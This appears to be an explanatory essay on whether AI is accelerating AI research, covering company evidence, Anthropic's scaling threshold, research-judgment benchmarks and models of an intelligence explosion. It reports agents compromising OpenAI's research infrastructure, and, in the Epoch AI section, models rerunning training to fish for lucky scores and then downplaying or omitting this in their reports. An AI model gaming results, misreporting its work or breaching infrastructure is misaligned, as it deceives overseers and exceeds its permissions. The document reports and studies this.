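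By November the agents were independently completing 46% of research tasks that take two to four hours. In *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, Udinmwen (2026) reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs finished models. An average speed-up doesn't show such large differences between tasks.

Agents can also slow a company down. On July 20 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down the service it used for training, brought it back with heavy restrictions, and paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Two weeks is about 4% of a year, which is small compared with a doubling of pace, but the loss would not show up in counts of code and experiments per person. The company also had other uses for its chips. When it placed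 further restrictions on its Astra models in August, computing power for those models fell by 59% in a week, and about 85% of the computing power they lost went to other models.

None of this shows how much faster OpenAI's models are improving because of AI, since there is no otherwise identical OpenAI without agents to compare it with. The company believes that agents are meaningfully accelerating its research, but it expects overall progress to lag behind the figures for usage and code because the tasks that AI cannot yet do will take up more and more of its researchers' time.

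### Anthropic's threshold

Whether AI has doubled the pace matters to Anthropic for another reason. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out how it will handle dangerous capabilities, contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, summarises the two conditions in the version that took effect in July 2026:

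1. Anthropic observes or expects overall progress in capabilities to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research.
2. The acceleration is plausibly due to AI automating research, and not to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

In June, Anthropic said AI was well short of doubling the speed of its research. According to Benzinga (2026), the company said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but had not yet doubled its speed, and that it was less confident than before because its most concrete tests no longer captured further gains. In the private version of the report, according to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under 2x. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the speedup might plausibly have passed 2x already. METR calculated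 a speedup of 1.97x from one of the private report's leading indicators.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. In early November, Anthropic wrote in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration.

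Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, thinks that Anthropic has already met both conditions. METR found that progress had roughly doubled, which meets the first condition, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the speed-up, which meets the second. The wording supports Cotra's view, because Anthropic only has to "observe or expect" the doubling and AI only has to be a plausible cause.

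The case is weaker if AI alone has to produce the whole doubling, since 80% of METR's main estimate comes to 1.7. METR's baseline is also a problem. As Cotra describes the policy, it compares progress with the fastest sustained rate, but METR used the average for March 2024 to October 2025, which included Anthropic's slow months. In Epoch AI's public scores, Anthropic's best model gained about 15 points in the year to February 2025, about a fifth more than its average rate over the whole period. Measured against that faster year, the 1.9 figure would fall to about 1.6. This is only a rough check, because the public index differs from AECI and choosing a year that ends with a jump overstates the rate. It does suggest that Anthropic could be just below or just above the threshold, depending on what counts as "sustained".

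### How much faster the researchers would have to be

Cotra infers from METR's estimate that if AI has doubled the overall pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more than that, because progress also depends on things other than their labour.

Using reasoning similar to Redwood Research's formula, Cotra estimates that research must have gone two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. With labour and computing power for experiments weighted equally, labour must then have sped up by the square of that factor, or four to nine times.

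Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. Before AI helped much, companies made up for ideas getting harder to find by hiring people and buying chips at a steady rate. The human workforce still grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to contribute more every month just to keep the new pace. Cotra therefore raises the estimate for today to about ten times, while stressing how uncertain it is, and finds that it agrees surprisingly well with the twelve times that staff reported on Slack. This agreement is weak support because of how Anthropic collected those answers.

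The result also depends heavily on which of METR's estimates is used. The table assumes that AI caused 80% of the acceleration, that two-thirds of progress comes from research (as in Redwood Research's formula), and that labour and experiments matter equally. It leaves out Cotra's last step, which adjusts for ideas getting harder to find.

| Acceleration of progress | Part due to AI alone | Labour speed-up needed |
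|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.3 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.3 times | 2.2 times |
| 1.9 times | 1.7 times | 4.3 times |
| 2.9 times | 2.5 times | 11 times |

METR's range is consistent with almost any view of how much AI helps. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times, based on how much code Anthropic's engineers wrote in the spring, would fit an acceleration of about 1.5 times. The fourfold gain that staff reported in March would fit an acceleration of slightly under 1.9 times.

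Cotra argues that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next twelve months. But the claim that AI has already sped up labour tenfold would be a very strong one, because by Amdahl's law this is possible only if AI has sped up at least 90% of what researchers used to spend their time on. Coding alone would hardly take up that much of their time, so AI would also have to be saving a great deal of time on design, analysis and the choice of experiments.

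## Whether AI can do the research that people still do

AI could speed up research labour tenfold only if it took over much of the work that calls for research judgment, or research taste. This is the skill of choosing which problems and experiments to pursue and which results to trust. Anthropic illustrates it with how its engineers advance. New engineers get a specific task, such as fixing an export button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why the network slows down under heavy load, and must find their own method. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter.

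Claude has quickly become able to do more of researchers' work, but not all of it. In May 2026 it succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it, up from 26% six months earlier, as judged by another instance of Claude. In one case, a routine upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer, not Claude, decided that this was the problem to solve, but Claude then found the single debugging setting responsible in about two hours. The same work would normally have taken a person two to three days.

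Full recursive self-improvement (RSI) would require AI to make those decisions too. In *What Improves, Who Drives It*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) use the word "improver" for whatever proposes, tests and selects changes to an AI system. In RSI, the improver itself has to improve, whereas a fixed training recipe written by people could produce better and better AI programmers without getting any better itself. Liu and colleagues see two main difficulties, both of which researchers handle using judgment: working out which part of a system is holding it back, and getting feedback that reliably shows whether a change helped.

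### When people set the goal and the score

In Anthropic's code-optimization test, Claude made code run about 52 times faster, while a skilled person made it run 4 times faster. This test required the least judgment, because Claude could time every attempt to see whether it had worked. Anthropic points out that the size of the speed-up depends heavily on how much the starting code can be improved, so the result doesn't mean that real training runs would go 52 times faster. The person's result also took at most a day's work, and a person with a month would presumably get further.

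A study that Anthropic published in April 2026 left much more to the agents. People may one day have to supervise models more capable than themselves, so safety researchers study whether a weak model can reliably supervise a strong one. The floor is how well the weak model does on its own, and the ceiling is how well the strong model does after training on correct answers. The score is the share of the gap that a method recovers:

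(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60% and the ceiling 80%, for example, a method that reached 65% would have recovered a quarter of the gap.

Two human researchers recovered about 23% of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared their findings, recovered 97%. The agents worked for 800 hours in total and used about $18,000 of computing power. If the two researchers each worked 40 hours, the agents spent ten times as long, so the scores exaggerate the agents' advantage per hour.

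People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, but the agents designed every experiment. The result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Many human ideas fail in the same way, so this doesn't prove that the agents reason worse than people. But an experienced researcher tries to predict whether a result from a small set-up will hold in a large one, and the scoring rules gave the agents no reason to do that.

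### Choosing the next step

Anthropic also examined real sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had set off on a detour. Various models read the session up to that point and proposed a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

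Claude Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, beat the researcher 51% of the time. Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This is progress, but the researcher had gone wrong at all of these moments, so a model could win without a brilliant suggestion. On a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

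Suppose researchers go wrong at a share q of such moments, and a model wins 64% of those and 20% of the others. The model then wins 0.64q + 0.20(1 − q) of the time overall, which is more than half only if q is above about 68%. Anthropic doesn't say how often its researchers go wrong, but two-thirds of the time would be surprisingly often. On these figures, Mythos Preview would be a poor replacement for the researcher but useful as a second opinion, provided the researcher can tell when to take it.

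### Designing a whole series of experiments

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested judgment over a longer stretch of work, using eight research tasks of the kind that AI companies face, such as preparing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. In one published example, which was not used in the test, the task is to choose the best set of 500 million tokens from a pool of about 5 billion in nine languages. The model under test describes an experiment, a fixed coding agent writes the code and runs it, and the model reads the report and decides what to try next. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours on one H100, a chip made for AI work.

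Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 experts who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each task under the same conditions, without AI help in designing experiments, and models were compared with the best attempt. If a model needs 10 chip-hours to reach a score that took the expert 20, its multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.15 to 4.37. An average attempt cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert.

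Since December 2025, the best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. But their final scores relative to the experts', regardless of computing power used, have doubled only every 14.6 months, with no sign of acceleration. Both trends can be right, because when scores climb steeply at first and then flatten out, a slightly better method may reach the expert's final score in half the time but end up only slightly ahead. The faster trend therefore means that models waste fewer experiments, not that their discoveries are getting twice as good every three months.

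The models were also bad at deciding which results to trust. Training the same model twice gives slightly different scores, so a small gain may be luck. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest experts measured this variation in their first experiment and later ignored any single improvement that was smaller than the variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check.

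In four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn then hid the scoring method from the models, because researchers seldom have a perfect measure of success. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few tasks, the drops could be due to chance. The experts used for comparison had also been able to see their scores. Still, both multipliers fell by more than half, as one would expect if the models rely on a clear score.

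In *TasteVal*, a model also sorted 540 of the AI submissions by originality and found none with a component that was new to the research literature. Most either tuned a known recipe or combined known parts. The experts' submissions contained no inventions either: 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known parts and 8% changed the structure of a known part. This suggests that neither people nor models needed to invent anything for a well-defined problem with 40 chip-hours available, so the result doesn't show that people invent things and models don't.

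### Choosing the problem

*TasteVal* gives the model a problem that somebody has already judged worth solving. Anthropic tested whether models can make that judgment themselves with a benchmark called TASTE, which consists of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research. For each pair, the model has to pick the proposal that experienced researchers would prefer. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, picked the researchers' choice 60% of the time when it reasoned at length and 48% when it reasoned briefly. Guessing would get 50%, and Anthropic estimates that other human researchers would agree with the answers 77% of the time. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the 60% is about ten points either way, so the best result is barely distinguishable from guessing.

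The human figure also needs a caveat, because when Anthropic first collected ratings, researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time. Agreement rose after the raters discussed their scores and Anthropic dropped the scores they were unsure about. So on most proposals, there may be no settled expert opinion for a model to learn or be judged against.

*rTaste* (2026) asked models to propose small experiments inspired by a recent paper. Most of the proposals were sound, but most either tested the paper's claims or extended the paper in a way many researchers would have thought of. Few opened a new direction. Checking a new paper's claims for a few dollars is valuable, but it is a different skill from knowing what to research next.

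### Finding a new method

In October 2026 Epoch AI tested whether a model could make a discovery of its own (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to each invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one, and gave each model 3,000 chip-hours and no internet access. Epoch AI compared the results with Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent method, invented by people, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

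On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain, apparently by copying earlier methods it had access to. Its method also made training much slower, and Epoch AI put the figure at 15% after adjusting for this. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their reasoning showed they knew this would inflate the results. Fable 5 wrote that the reruns were "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A company that relied on such reports would need people to check every one.

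Newer models, which had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, did better but still didn't match SDPO. GPT-6 Astra scored highest with a method that it based, without acknowledgment, on a partial reconstruction of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to build SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, and it also failed to match the original. These models had the idea and couldn't make it work, so a lack of ideas can't be the whole explanation.

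Kirgis and colleagues had found something similar in July, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave AI agents ample resources and the central questions of two research papers that were not yet public. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' authors rejected both results. Kirgis and colleagues chose this method because peer review at AI conferences is overstretched and partly random, and an accepted AI paper doesn't show how many others the reviewers rejected. Authors who have spent months on a question are much better informed than a hurried reviewer, though they may also be harder to please. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an article about the experiment, says the agents lacked creativity and judgment.

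### Whether the results conflict

Fable 5.1's multiplier on *TasteVal* was about 1.7, which is above the experts' level, though the margin of error includes results well below it. On Epoch AI's test, it couldn't reproduce a method it already had information about. Because both results come from the same model, the difference must come from the tests.

Both tests gave the models a score to aim at. But the experts in *TasteVal* had 40 chip-hours and needed only known parts, whereas SDPO is a published invention, and researchers try many ideas and publish the ones that work. Epoch AI had no control group of people who started from the same point with 3,000 chip-hours, and most of them might well have failed too. Its test shows that the models could not match a good published result, which is harder than matching what a typical researcher does in a month.

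The samples are also tiny. Epoch AI used one invention and Kirgis and colleagues used two questions, so choosing a different paper could have changed the results. *TasteVal* has eight tasks, and the multipliers on individual tasks often differ by a factor of ten or more.

The models in both *TasteVal* and Epoch AI's test were unreliable judges of their own results. Those in *TasteVal* seldom checked whether a gain was luck, and those in Epoch AI's test deliberately exploited luck to score better. This makes human checking harder to give up than the models' successes alone would suggest, because a company that can't trust its agents' reports still has to spend time verifying them.

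The successes and failures are therefore mostly consistent with each other. Models are very good at improving a score when they can try often and see the result immediately. They do worse when there is no score to improve, when existing methods aren't enough, or when somebody has to decide whether a finding is real.

### Why this is becoming harder to measure

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. Their November update for METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and others with no clear right answer. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that in one of the new tasks, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none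 of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

METR nevertheless rates newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". These ratings are hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless the bar is lower than usefulness. Both judgments required people to read the designs and form an opinion. A program can grade a thousand pieces of code overnight, but an expert needs time for each research plan, and the first round of ratings for TASTE suggests that a second expert might well disagree. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

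Ordinary work gives another view of the same problem. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including planning research projects, and graded them by the standards the group applies to people. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. In a later round with six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, none met the standard for an employee, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

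The gap between benchmark scores and real work can be very wide. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that benchmark scores imply models can complete with the length that OpenAI and Google measured on real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmarks implied tasks 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam adds that the gap is growing. Part of it may arise because staff probably hand over messier jobs as the models improve, so the real work gets harder while the benchmark stays the same. But a factor of 33 is too large to ignore, and any forecast of automated research based on benchmark scores has to explain it.

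### Whether progress needs much judgment at all

Anthropic responds to all these doubts by arguing that ideas like the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, arrive years apart, and that most progress in between is incremental. Researchers make something bigger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Anthropic cites Edison's remark that genius is 1% inspiration and 99% perspiration, and says AI is automating the perspiration. If that is right, companies could automate most AI research without building a system that has good research taste.

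The experts in *TasteVal* lend this some support, since they also got their best results by combining known parts. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, which distinguishes shallow improvements from deep ones, describes a case that also lends it some support. An AI system made a piece of code used in AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, more than 15% faster than the best human version. The engineers who set the task said the AI's approach was similar to that of the best humans, "but executed better".

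The same article also shows why counting ideas can mislead. In a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, a new way of adjusting the model's parameters, called Muon, cut the training time by 21%, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Deep ideas like this one can be rare and still account for a good part of the progress. They may also create later incremental work, since people could spend years refining the Transformer only because somebody had invented it. A company that automated all the refining might progress very fast for a while and then run out of ideas worth refining.

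Incremental work also requires judgment. Somebody has to choose which of a hundred small changes to try at full scale, where a single run can occupy a huge number of chips for months. Anthropic estimates that setting direction is less than a tenth of the work. If it took 5% of researchers' time and AI did everything else instantly, they could work at most 20 times faster, by Amdahl's law. If judgment of every kind took 30% of their time, the limit would be 3.3 times.

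Even these limits depend on the amount of judging staying the same while everything else speeds up. Anthropic reports that its staff now have far more ideas, tools and simulations than they can pursue. If agents produce ten times as many results and a person still has to decide which ones to believe, that person has ten times as much judging to do. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and they realize how little of the recent work they had understood. People in that position may find it harder to judge well, however much time they have.

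So the argument from perspiration supports a large acceleration, as METR's company-wide figures also suggest, but it doesn't support RSI. AI would also need judgment for that, and researchers disagree about whether its lack of judgment is a lasting barrier.

Anthropic suspects that more data and computing power can give AI the judgment of a great researcher. Models once failed at explaining jokes and solving linguistic riddles, but later learned to do both. Anthropic also concedes that this judgment might be different. The main reason to think so is that companies train models with reinforcement learning, which works best where a program can check the answer quickly, as in mathematics and coding. It may take a year to find out whether a research direction was a good choice, and by then many other things have changed.

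This barrier already looks weak for the design of experiments. *TasteVal* is a quick, checkable measure of that skill, and a company could train models on tasks like it. Jaffe and Sherburn suspect that the leading companies haven't yet done so, which would mean that the recent gains came from general improvement. Simple changes to how a model goes about its work may also help. When Jaffe and Sherburn made Opus 5.0 keep thinking between experiments, it began to predict its results and set conditions for abandoning a run. Its multiplier rose by an estimated 38%, though the margin of error includes no gain.

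Other parts of judgment are improving more slowly. Jaffe and Sherburn also asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments. The best models had closed about half the gap between a naive guess and the most accurate prediction that random variation allows. At the current rate, they would not close 90% of it until October 2030. Nobody has shown that models are quickly getting better at choosing problems, partly because nobody has a good way to measure that skill.

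The evidence fits a barrier that still exists but is weakening unevenly, fastest where feedback is quick. The rest of the barrier may not last, since the scores for next steps and for designing tests both rose within a year. But the three-month doubling can't safely be extended to the choice of problems, which *TasteVal* doesn't test. Even an AI with perfect judgment would face other limits. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points to computing power, data that only real-world experiments can supply, and bottlenecks that nobody has noticed because they aren't yet slowing anything down.

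## When progress feeds on itself: the intelligence explosion and the singularity

If AI systems acquired the judgment they lack and took over AI research completely, progress would be faster than under human researchers. It could then stay at the new speed, slow down as ideas ran out, or keep accelerating. Only continued acceleration would be an intelligence explosion, which many people call the singularity, although that word has at least three meanings.

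### Three meanings of "singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity becomes infinite, as 1/x does when x shrinks to zero. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in 1958, recalling a conversation with John von Neumann about technology accelerating towards a point beyond which human life could not go on as before. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the word with a 1993 essay, *The Coming Technological Singularity*, and expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He cared most about the fact that nobody could predict what would follow. Novelists had already met this problem, because they couldn't write convincingly about minds far cleverer than their own.

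In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), the inventor Ray Kurzweil used "singularity" to mean a period of extremely fast technological change, which he dated to about 2045. He did not expect anything to become infinite. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) quotes his doubt that anyone could get "infinite knowledge, or infinite information processing, from a finite world". In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers restated I. J. Good's 1965 argument as explicit premises: people will build AI as capable as themselves, that AI will lead to AI more capable than any human, and this will lead to AI as far above us as we are above mice. Chalmers allowed decades for each of the last two steps, and his argument involves no infinite quantity.

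"Singularity" can mean infinite growth in a model, very fast change, or the end of prediction, and any of these can happen without the others. A quantity can become infinite without anything strange going on. Ord gives the example of the average time a machine runs between failures, which becomes infinite once the machine stops failing. Similarly, an AI model that perfectly did every task of the tested kind, however long, would have an infinite time horizon by METR's measure, but might still be worse than people at many other things. Change can be very fast without heading for infinity, and the future can be impossible to predict even if change is slow. It is easy to show that nothing real becomes infinite, but that is little evidence about whether AI could transform the world in a few years.

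### A model of progress that feeds on itself

The usual model comes from economics. Charles Jones devised it in 1995 to explain why countries need more and more researchers just to keep growing at the same rate. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, so that doubling A lets the same chips do twice as much useful work, and let L be the amount of research labour. Software then improves at the rate

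dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β),

where δ is a constant. The exponent λ measures the gain from more labour. It is normally below 1, because people who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts. If λ is 0.8, twice as many researchers achieve 2^0.8, or about 1.7, times as much. The exponent β measures how much harder ideas become to find as the software gets better.

While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, L depends on A, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. If the number of chips stays the same, L is proportional to A. Substituting this into the formula and dividing both sides by A gives

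growth rate of A = k × A^(λ−β),

where k is another constant. Better software now has two opposite effects on the growth rate. It supplies more labour, which raises the rate through λ, and it leaves harder problems behind, which lowers the rate through β. Growth accelerates if λ is greater than β.

Researchers usually express this with a single number, the returns to research effort, r = λ/β. It is the number of times software doubles in efficiency when the total research effort spent on it doubles. If r is above 1, growth accelerates. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential, and if r is below 1, it slows down. (Ord uses the letter r for 1 + λ − β, which has a different value but also passes 1 when λ equals β.)

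Suppose the first doubling under full automation takes six months. If λ − β is 0.2 (for example, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.6), each doubling takes 2^−0.2, or about 0.87, times as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 6 / (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, which is a singularity in the mathematical sense. If λ − β is −0.2, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the one before, and there is no explosion.

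| | λ − β = 0.2 | λ − β = 0 | λ − β = −0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length of 1st doubling | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months |
| Length of 2nd doubling | 5.2 months | 6 months | 6.9 months |
| Length of 10th doubling | 1.7 months | 6 months | 21 months |
| Length of 20th doubling | 13 days | 6 months | 7 years |
| Time for all 20 | 43 months | 10 years | 50 years |

The cases end up very far apart, but they look alike at first. After two doublings, which make the software four times as efficient, the explosive case is less than two months ahead of the one that fizzles out. At that stage, a company would need very good measurements to tell which case it was in.

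### Why the curve stops short of infinity

World population once followed a curve like this, but the acceleration didn't last. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) uses it as an example of accelerating growth. From the year 0, successive doublings took about 1,100 years, then 660, 140, 60 and 40, because more people came up with more ways to produce food, and more food supported more people. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a formula for accelerating growth to two thousand years of population data and calculated that population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026. Growth began to slow within a decade, and on that date the world had a little over eight billion people.

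AI software would meet limits too. Forethought, a research group, expects r to drop below 1 eventually, which would make any acceleration just the lower part of an S-shaped curve. Ord, who works on AI governance at Oxford, lists several possible limits: even the best program can get only so much out of a given chip, some skills need data that nobody has collected, and some problems, such as predicting chaotic systems far ahead, may be too hard for any intelligence. An intelligence explosion could also stop far below these limits.

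Ord's more original point is that AI improves in rounds, whereas the formula treats improvement as continuous. In each round, researchers find an improvement, train a model that uses it and put that model to work on the next improvement. Ord calls the length of a round the generation time. If rounds can't get shorter than some minimum, only finitely many fit into any finite period. Each adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however large the gains are. Ord proves that growth can become infinite in a finite time only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one.

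In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AI researchers who double the speed of computers in two years. They then run twice as fast themselves, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that takes six months, and computer speed becomes infinite after four years. If no doubling could take less than three months, speed would eventually grow exponentially, by a factor of sixteen each year, and would never become infinite.

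In the worked example above, the twentieth doubling takes 13 days, but a full training run can last three months or more. Some improvements, such as better tools and instructions for a finished model, need no training run. Ord expects these would soon run out if the model stayed the same.

An explosion in the ordinary sense is still possible. Even with rounds of fixed length, growth can outpace every exponential if each round brings a larger percentage gain than the last. Ord finds a less extreme path quite plausible, in which progress would accelerate while AI took over the work and shortened the rounds, settle at a very fast steady rate once the rounds could get no shorter, and level off as the software approached its limits. That would still be dangerous, because a steady pace ten times the human one would bring ten years of progress every year.

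### How large r is

Researchers estimate r by comparing the improvement in a type of software with the amount of research that went into it. Forethought collects estimates, mostly from Epoch AI, of 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard kind of optimization problem), 1.4 for training image-recognition models and 3.5 for programs that solve logical problems.

These figures cover only efficiency, meaning getting the same result with less computing power. Better software also lets AI do new things, which raises r, while a shortage of chips for experiments lowers it. After allowing for both, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden estimated r at 1.2 in 2025, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. Daniel Eth and Davidson considered 0.5 to 2 reasonable. Forethought concludes that software alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress, leaving aside regulation and other human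 obstacles.

A range of 0.4 to 3.6 for r includes almost every possible future. Suppose again that the first doubling takes six months and that λ is 0.6. If r is 3.6, ten doublings take 22 months and the curve becomes vertical about a month later. If r is 0.4, the tenth doubling alone takes 137 years. With the central estimate of 1.2, ten doublings take 45 months, compared with 60 at a constant pace, and a person living through that acceleration might not notice it. The difference between 1.2 and 3.6 is enormous, while the practical difference between 0.95 and 1.05 is small for years, even though much of the debate is about whether r is above 1.

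AI could also improve the chips. Forethought estimates r at about 4 for chip technology, and gives this feedback loop a 65% chance of sustaining acceleration by itself. It gives an 80% chance to a third loop, in which robots build chip factories and could then make more robots. When loops run together, their r values add up, so Forethought's estimate rises to 75% for software and chip technology combined, and to 90% for all three. But the loops with better odds are slower. Ord notes that designing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines takes decades, while finding a better way of training models takes months.

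### Whether ideas get too hard to find

The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) that good ideas become harder to find, and that growth that keeps accelerating is so unusual that anyone who predicts it needs strong evidence. One of his examples is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Nicholas Bloom and three other economists found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

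The same history can support the opposite conclusion. Over those roughly four decades, chip density doubled about twenty times, while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or a little over four doublings. Dividing the first number of doublings by the second gives an r of about 5, which is also Forethought's starting figure for chip technology before adjustments. Ideas did become harder to find, but each doubling of research effort still produced several doublings of density. If the chips had been doing the research, progress would have accelerated. Chips are a favourable case, however, since few fields have achieved so many doublings with so little extra effort.

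Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance, for instance in chess. Ord's account of chess ratings provides an answer. A chess rating is a logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, which can be read from the odds that one player beats another. Chess programs have improved linearly on the rating scale and exponentially on the basic one, and neither scale is more correct. The same point counts against some enthusiasts, because a claim that intelligence will double every month is meaningless unless it specifies a scale. The feedback loop depends on how much a better system speeds up the next round of research.

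Thorstad has a good case on the burden of proof, because the direct evidence is a few noisy estimates that fall on both sides of the threshold.

### Whether computing power would hold research back

Automated AI researchers are programs, so a company can run more of them as software gets more efficient, but their experiments still need chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. If a million automated researchers had to share the chips that a thousand people use today, most of them might spend their time waiting for chips.

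How serious this is depends on how far labour can replace experiments. Economists measure that with the elasticity of substitution (σ), the same measure used earlier for how well code can replace other work. The table shows the speed of research when labour multiplies and the number of chips stays fixed, assuming labour and chips matter equally at the start.

| σ | 10 times the labour | 100 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
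|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 0.8 | 2.7 times | 5.3 times | 16 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times | no limit |
| 1.25 | 3.6 times | 17 times | no limit |

If σ is 0.5, the objection is decisive, because even infinitely many AI researchers could only double today's pace. If σ is 0.8, the limit is 16 times today's pace, which is high enough to allow an upheaval. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate σ from how companies responded when the relative prices of labour and chips changed. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. One difficulty is that nobody knows whether experiments have to get bigger as the models do.

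Optimists answer that researchers with good judgment need fewer experiments. In *TasteVal*, Claude Opus 5.5 needed less than half the computing power of the best human expert to reach the same results, so better AI researchers would get more out of the same chips. More efficient software also reduces the computing power each experiment needs. The number of chips would soon grow too, because more capable models earn more money, which the company can spend on more chips. Cunningham and colleagues show that this economic loop, though slower, could make progress accelerate even where the software loop is slightly too weak to do so alone.

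METR found that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes this as evidence against the most extreme version of the objection, in which extra labour hardly helps unless the supply of chips grows too. Davidson finds another version more plausible, in which the shortage of chips caps progress at several times today's pace, but a doubling is too small to test it.

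Even the limited conclusion depends on what else changed at Anthropic. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, points out that METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training but not for experiments. In Redwood Research's model, if computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, that alone would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. Its growth probably did speed up to some extent, because a company has good reason to give more chips to researchers who become more productive. If so, the doubling is partly evidence of how much chips matter.

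A related objection is that progress in training methods may depend on larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues cite work by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that training methods improved about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. In an extreme version of the objection, new methods would stop helping once they needed more chips than were available, and AI researchers with a fixed supply would soon have nothing useful left to discover. The reply is that researchers have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected more chips every year, and that with a fixed supply they would look for other methods. Cunningham and colleagues think this might work, but nobody has had a reason to try it on a large scale.

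### How strong the loop is now

In the simplest model, doubling software efficiency doubles the research labour. METR researcher Cunningham and eight other economists tried to measure this link rather than assume it. They wanted to know whether AI progress could already keep accelerating without extra staff, chips or other outside help, which they call self-sustaining acceleration.

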